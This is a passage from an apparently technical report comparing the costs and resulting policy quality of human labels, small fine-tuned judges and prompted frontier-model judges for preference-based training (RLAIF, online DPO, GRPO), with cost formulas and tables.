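A small fine-tuned judge is cheap to run and train. If it scores responses separately, it doesn't have to compare them again in the opposite order or write an explanation, so even a 7-billion-parameter judge could label 50,000 short conversations for less than 2 dollars at the GPU speeds assumed above. Afzali and colleagues report that their small judges took 2,450 seconds to train, about half the 4,978 seconds that Tao and Li's procedure required. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the 2,450 seconds of training would cost about 1.40 dollars for each GPU used.

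The main expense of a small judge is the human labels it learns from. In Tao and Li's main experiment, the 125-million-parameter judge learned from 50,000 human labels, which would have cost about 33,500 dollars at 2023 prices. Labeling the other 50,000 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost about 2,900 dollars and required no training labels. In their smallest setting, the judge learned from 6,250 human labels, which would have cost about 4,200 dollars, while labeling the remaining 93,750 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost 5,400 dollars. So the small judge was cheaper only when it needed few human labels and had many pairs to label.

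In general, training a judge on $H$ human labels pays off once the number of pairs to be labeled exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{H \times \text{price of a human label}}{\text{price of a label from the prompted judge}}$$

This ignores the fine-tuned judge's own running cost, which is negligible here. With human labels at 0.67 dollars, the thresholds are:

| Prompted alternative | Judge trained on 6,250 human labels | Judge trained on 50,000 human labels |
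|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73,000 pairs | 590,000 pairs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 230,000 pairs | 1.8 million pairs |
| Claude Fable 5.2, long reasoning | 24,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 million pairs | 150 million pairs |

Cost alone would now rarely justify buying human labels to replace a cheap hosted judge. The better reason to buy them is to fine-tune a judge on the task, which makes it more accurate. A developer can also reuse the judge, which spreads the cost over more pairs.

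The first few thousand labels help most. Afzali and colleagues used combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, and each tenth of it contains about 7,100 labels, which would cost about $4,700 at the 2023 price. Adding the second tenth raised OPT-125M's agreement with annotators by 3.5 points, while adding the fourth raised it by less than one point.

They also trained a policy with confidence-weighted labels from a judge that had seen 20 percent of the human labels. It did about as well as a policy trained on all the human labels (70.3 versus 69.7 percent on their gold measure). At 2023 prices, this would save about $38,000 out of $47,000. Scores in their experiments vary by more than 0.6 points, so this difference isn't evidence that the judge's labels produce a better policy.

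### When public labels are enough

If suitable human labels already exist, the small judge becomes one of the cheapest options. Anthropic's public conversations include 112,000 training pairs, which would cost about $75,000 to relabel at the 2023 price. A developer who can use them to train a judge pays only a few dollars for computing. Developers can also avoid labeling costs for Reddit summarization by using the 92,000 public comparisons of Reddit summaries.

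Public labels work only if they reward what the developer wants. Afzali and colleagues trained judges on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then used each judge to label the same balanced set of pairs. When the share of harmlessness labels rose from 50 to 80 percent, the resulting policy's helpfulness score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 percent. When helpfulness labels made up 80 percent instead, the harmlessness score fell from 57.1 to 52.2 percent. Confidence weighting reduced these losses only slightly. Changing the balance between two relevant kinds of label lowered scores by four or five points, so labels for a different task could lower them more.

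A developer working on legal drafting or an underrepresented language may therefore still need to buy labels. But buying a few hundred human labels to check a prompted judge could be a better first step than buying several thousand to train a new one.

### Labels made once and calls made throughout training

Lee and colleagues point out that an even larger judge than PaLM 2 L need not be prohibitively expensive in ordinary RLAIF, because it labels the data once and the reward model does the rest. With a live judge, the cost grows with the length of training:

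$$\text{total cost} = T \times B \times k \times c_{\text{call}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training steps, $B$ is the number of prompts per step, $k$ is the number of judge calls per prompt, and $c_{\text{call}}$ is the price of a call. Online DPO needs two calls per prompt if the judge compares the two responses in both orders. GRPO with eight responses per prompt needs eight calls if the judge scores each response separately.

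The summarization experiment by Lee and colleagues is a realistic example. They trained on about 117,000 posts for eight passes in batches of 128, which makes 936,000 summaries over about 7,300 steps. Rating each summary once with a live judge takes five times as many calls as labeling the 92,000 comparison pairs in both orders. The table gives costs in dollars and assumes that each rating takes 500 input tokens and one output token, or 2,000 output tokens again for the long-reasoning version.

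| Judge | 92,000 pairs labeled once | 936,000 live ratings | 936,000 live ratings, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,700 | 3,800 | 79,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 47 | 980 |
| Open model, 8B | 7 | 13 | 530 |

Without reasoning, live ratings cost only about twice as much as fixed labels, because each call is shorter. With long reasoning, the frontier judge costs more than the $62,000 that human labels for all the fixed pairs would have cost in 2023. Developers also repeat training runs to compare settings, and they must pay for live ratings again in each run, while they can reuse fixed labels for free.

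Waiting for the judge also costs money. If each of the 7,300 steps pauses for 10 seconds, the run takes 20 hours longer. Eight rented GPUs sitting idle for that time would cost about 325 dollars, seven times the bill for GPT-6 Luna's short ratings. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting the policy write new responses while the judge assesses earlier ones, but the policy then trains on slightly outdated outputs. They cannot use the discounts for slow requests, since a two-hour wait at every step would stretch the run to more than a year and a half. The open judge with long reasoning would need 11 days on one GPU, so finishing in a day would take at least 11 GPUs.

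A cheap judge that is good enough for labeling a fixed dataset may fail when it has to label a policy's new outputs during training. Afzali and colleagues used their fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge in online DPO with a 3-billion-parameter policy. On the conversations, the trained policy beat its starting point on 56.3 percent of prompts by the gold measure, and on 55.1 percent with confidence weighting. When a public reward model of about the same size replaced their judge, the figure was 85.3 percent. On the summaries, it was 66.9 percent with the public model, 44.1 percent with their judge, and 46.2 percent with their judge and confidence weighting.

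The two judges would cost about the same to run, so price per call does not explain the difference in their results. Afzali and colleagues attribute their judge's poor results to its training on a fixed set of pairs, which became less and less like the policy's new responses. The public reward model was trained on different data, which may have suited the task or the gold evaluator better.

### The cost-quality curve

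The next table combines estimated judge costs with the policy results from earlier sections. Google has not published sizes for PaLM 2, so the estimates use the 8-billion-parameter open model's cost for XS and Fable 5.2's price for L. For GPT-4 and human labels, they use 2023 prices. The story-writing estimate assumes 1,500 input tokens per comparison. The costs are therefore rough, and they exclude policy training.

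| Task and measure | Judge | Judge cost (dollars) | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human win rate over starting model | PaLM 2 XS, fixed labels | 7 | 68% |
| | PaLM 2 L, fixed labels | 1,700 | 71% |
| | Human annotators, fixed labels | 62,000 | 73% |
| | PaLM 2 XS, live ratings | 13 | 74% |
| Conversations, gold reward | OPT-125M, fine-tuned | under 2, plus 33,500 for training labels | 4.84 |
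| | GPT-4, prompted | 2,900 | below 4.84 |
| | Human annotators | 33,500 | 4.63 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | PairRM, 0.4B | a few | 40.3% |
| | ArmoRM, 8B | a few | 48.2% |
| Stories, peak rating with a live judge | Qwen3, 4B | 4 | 1488 |
| | Qwen3, 8B | 7 | 1549 |
| | Qwen3, 14B | 13 | 1719 |

Paying more for labels improves quality least when the labels are fixed and the task is summarization. There, the large judge's labels cost more than 200 times as much as the small judge's and raise the win rate by three points. Human labels cost 36 times as much as the large judge's and add two more points. Live ratings from the small judge cost only a few dollars more than its fixed labels. Corrected for length, the win rate was 65 percent with live ratings, compared with 59 to 61 percent for the three policies trained on fixed labels, so changing how the judge was used raised the win rate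 more than changing the source of the labels.

Quality rises much faster with spending for chat and stories, where a few extra dollars bought clear gains on the reported measures. However, the chat judges differed in more than size, and the story ratings came from a model related to the story judges. In the live summarization experiment by Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2 L brought a large benefit, but at the stand-in prices, 256,000 comparisons would cost about $4,600 with L and $20 with XS.

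Only results for the same task and measure belong on one curve. A gold reward of 4.84 can't be converted to a win rate, and 74 percent as judged by people isn't equivalent to 74 percent as judged by a model. The two AI judges of conversations differ in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. No published experiment has trained the same policy with judges ranging from a small open model to a 2026 frontier model and had people rate the results.

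### Buying more labels from a cheaper judge

Instead of paying for a better judge, a developer can buy more labels from a cheaper one. If errors are random, PaLM 2 XS needs about 4.9 times as many pairs as L to provide the same signal, as calculated earlier. Every additional pair also has a cost $g$ besides its label, for writing the two responses and training on them. The cheaper judge is the better buy when

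$$4.9\,(c_{\text{small}} + g) < c_{\text{large}} + g$$

At the stand-in prices of 0.08 and 18 dollars per 1,000 labels, getting more labels from the small judge is cheaper than buying better labels as long as $g$, the cost of generating and training on the extra pairs, is below about 4.60 dollars per 1,000 pairs. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, writing two 300-token responses per pair costs about 0.17 dollars per 1,000 pairs at the speeds assumed above, and training on them might cost about as much again, which would put $g$ well below that limit. For a policy with more than a hundred billion parameters, the extra generation and training could cost more than the better labels.

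The result is different for judges close in price. GPT-6 Luna costs about three times as much as the open model, so if the accuracy gap between them were as large as the gap between PaLM 2 L and XS, Luna's labels would be the better buy even with $g$ at zero. Extra labels also do not correct a judge's systematic biases.

Adding cheap AI labels to expensive human ones may also do little to improve the policy. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels together with PaLM 2 L's labels. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 71 percent of comparisons, compared with 74 percent for a policy trained with human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the two policies about equally. Lee and colleagues suggest two other approaches: collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first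 and then buying human labels for the improved policy's own responses. They did not test the second approach.
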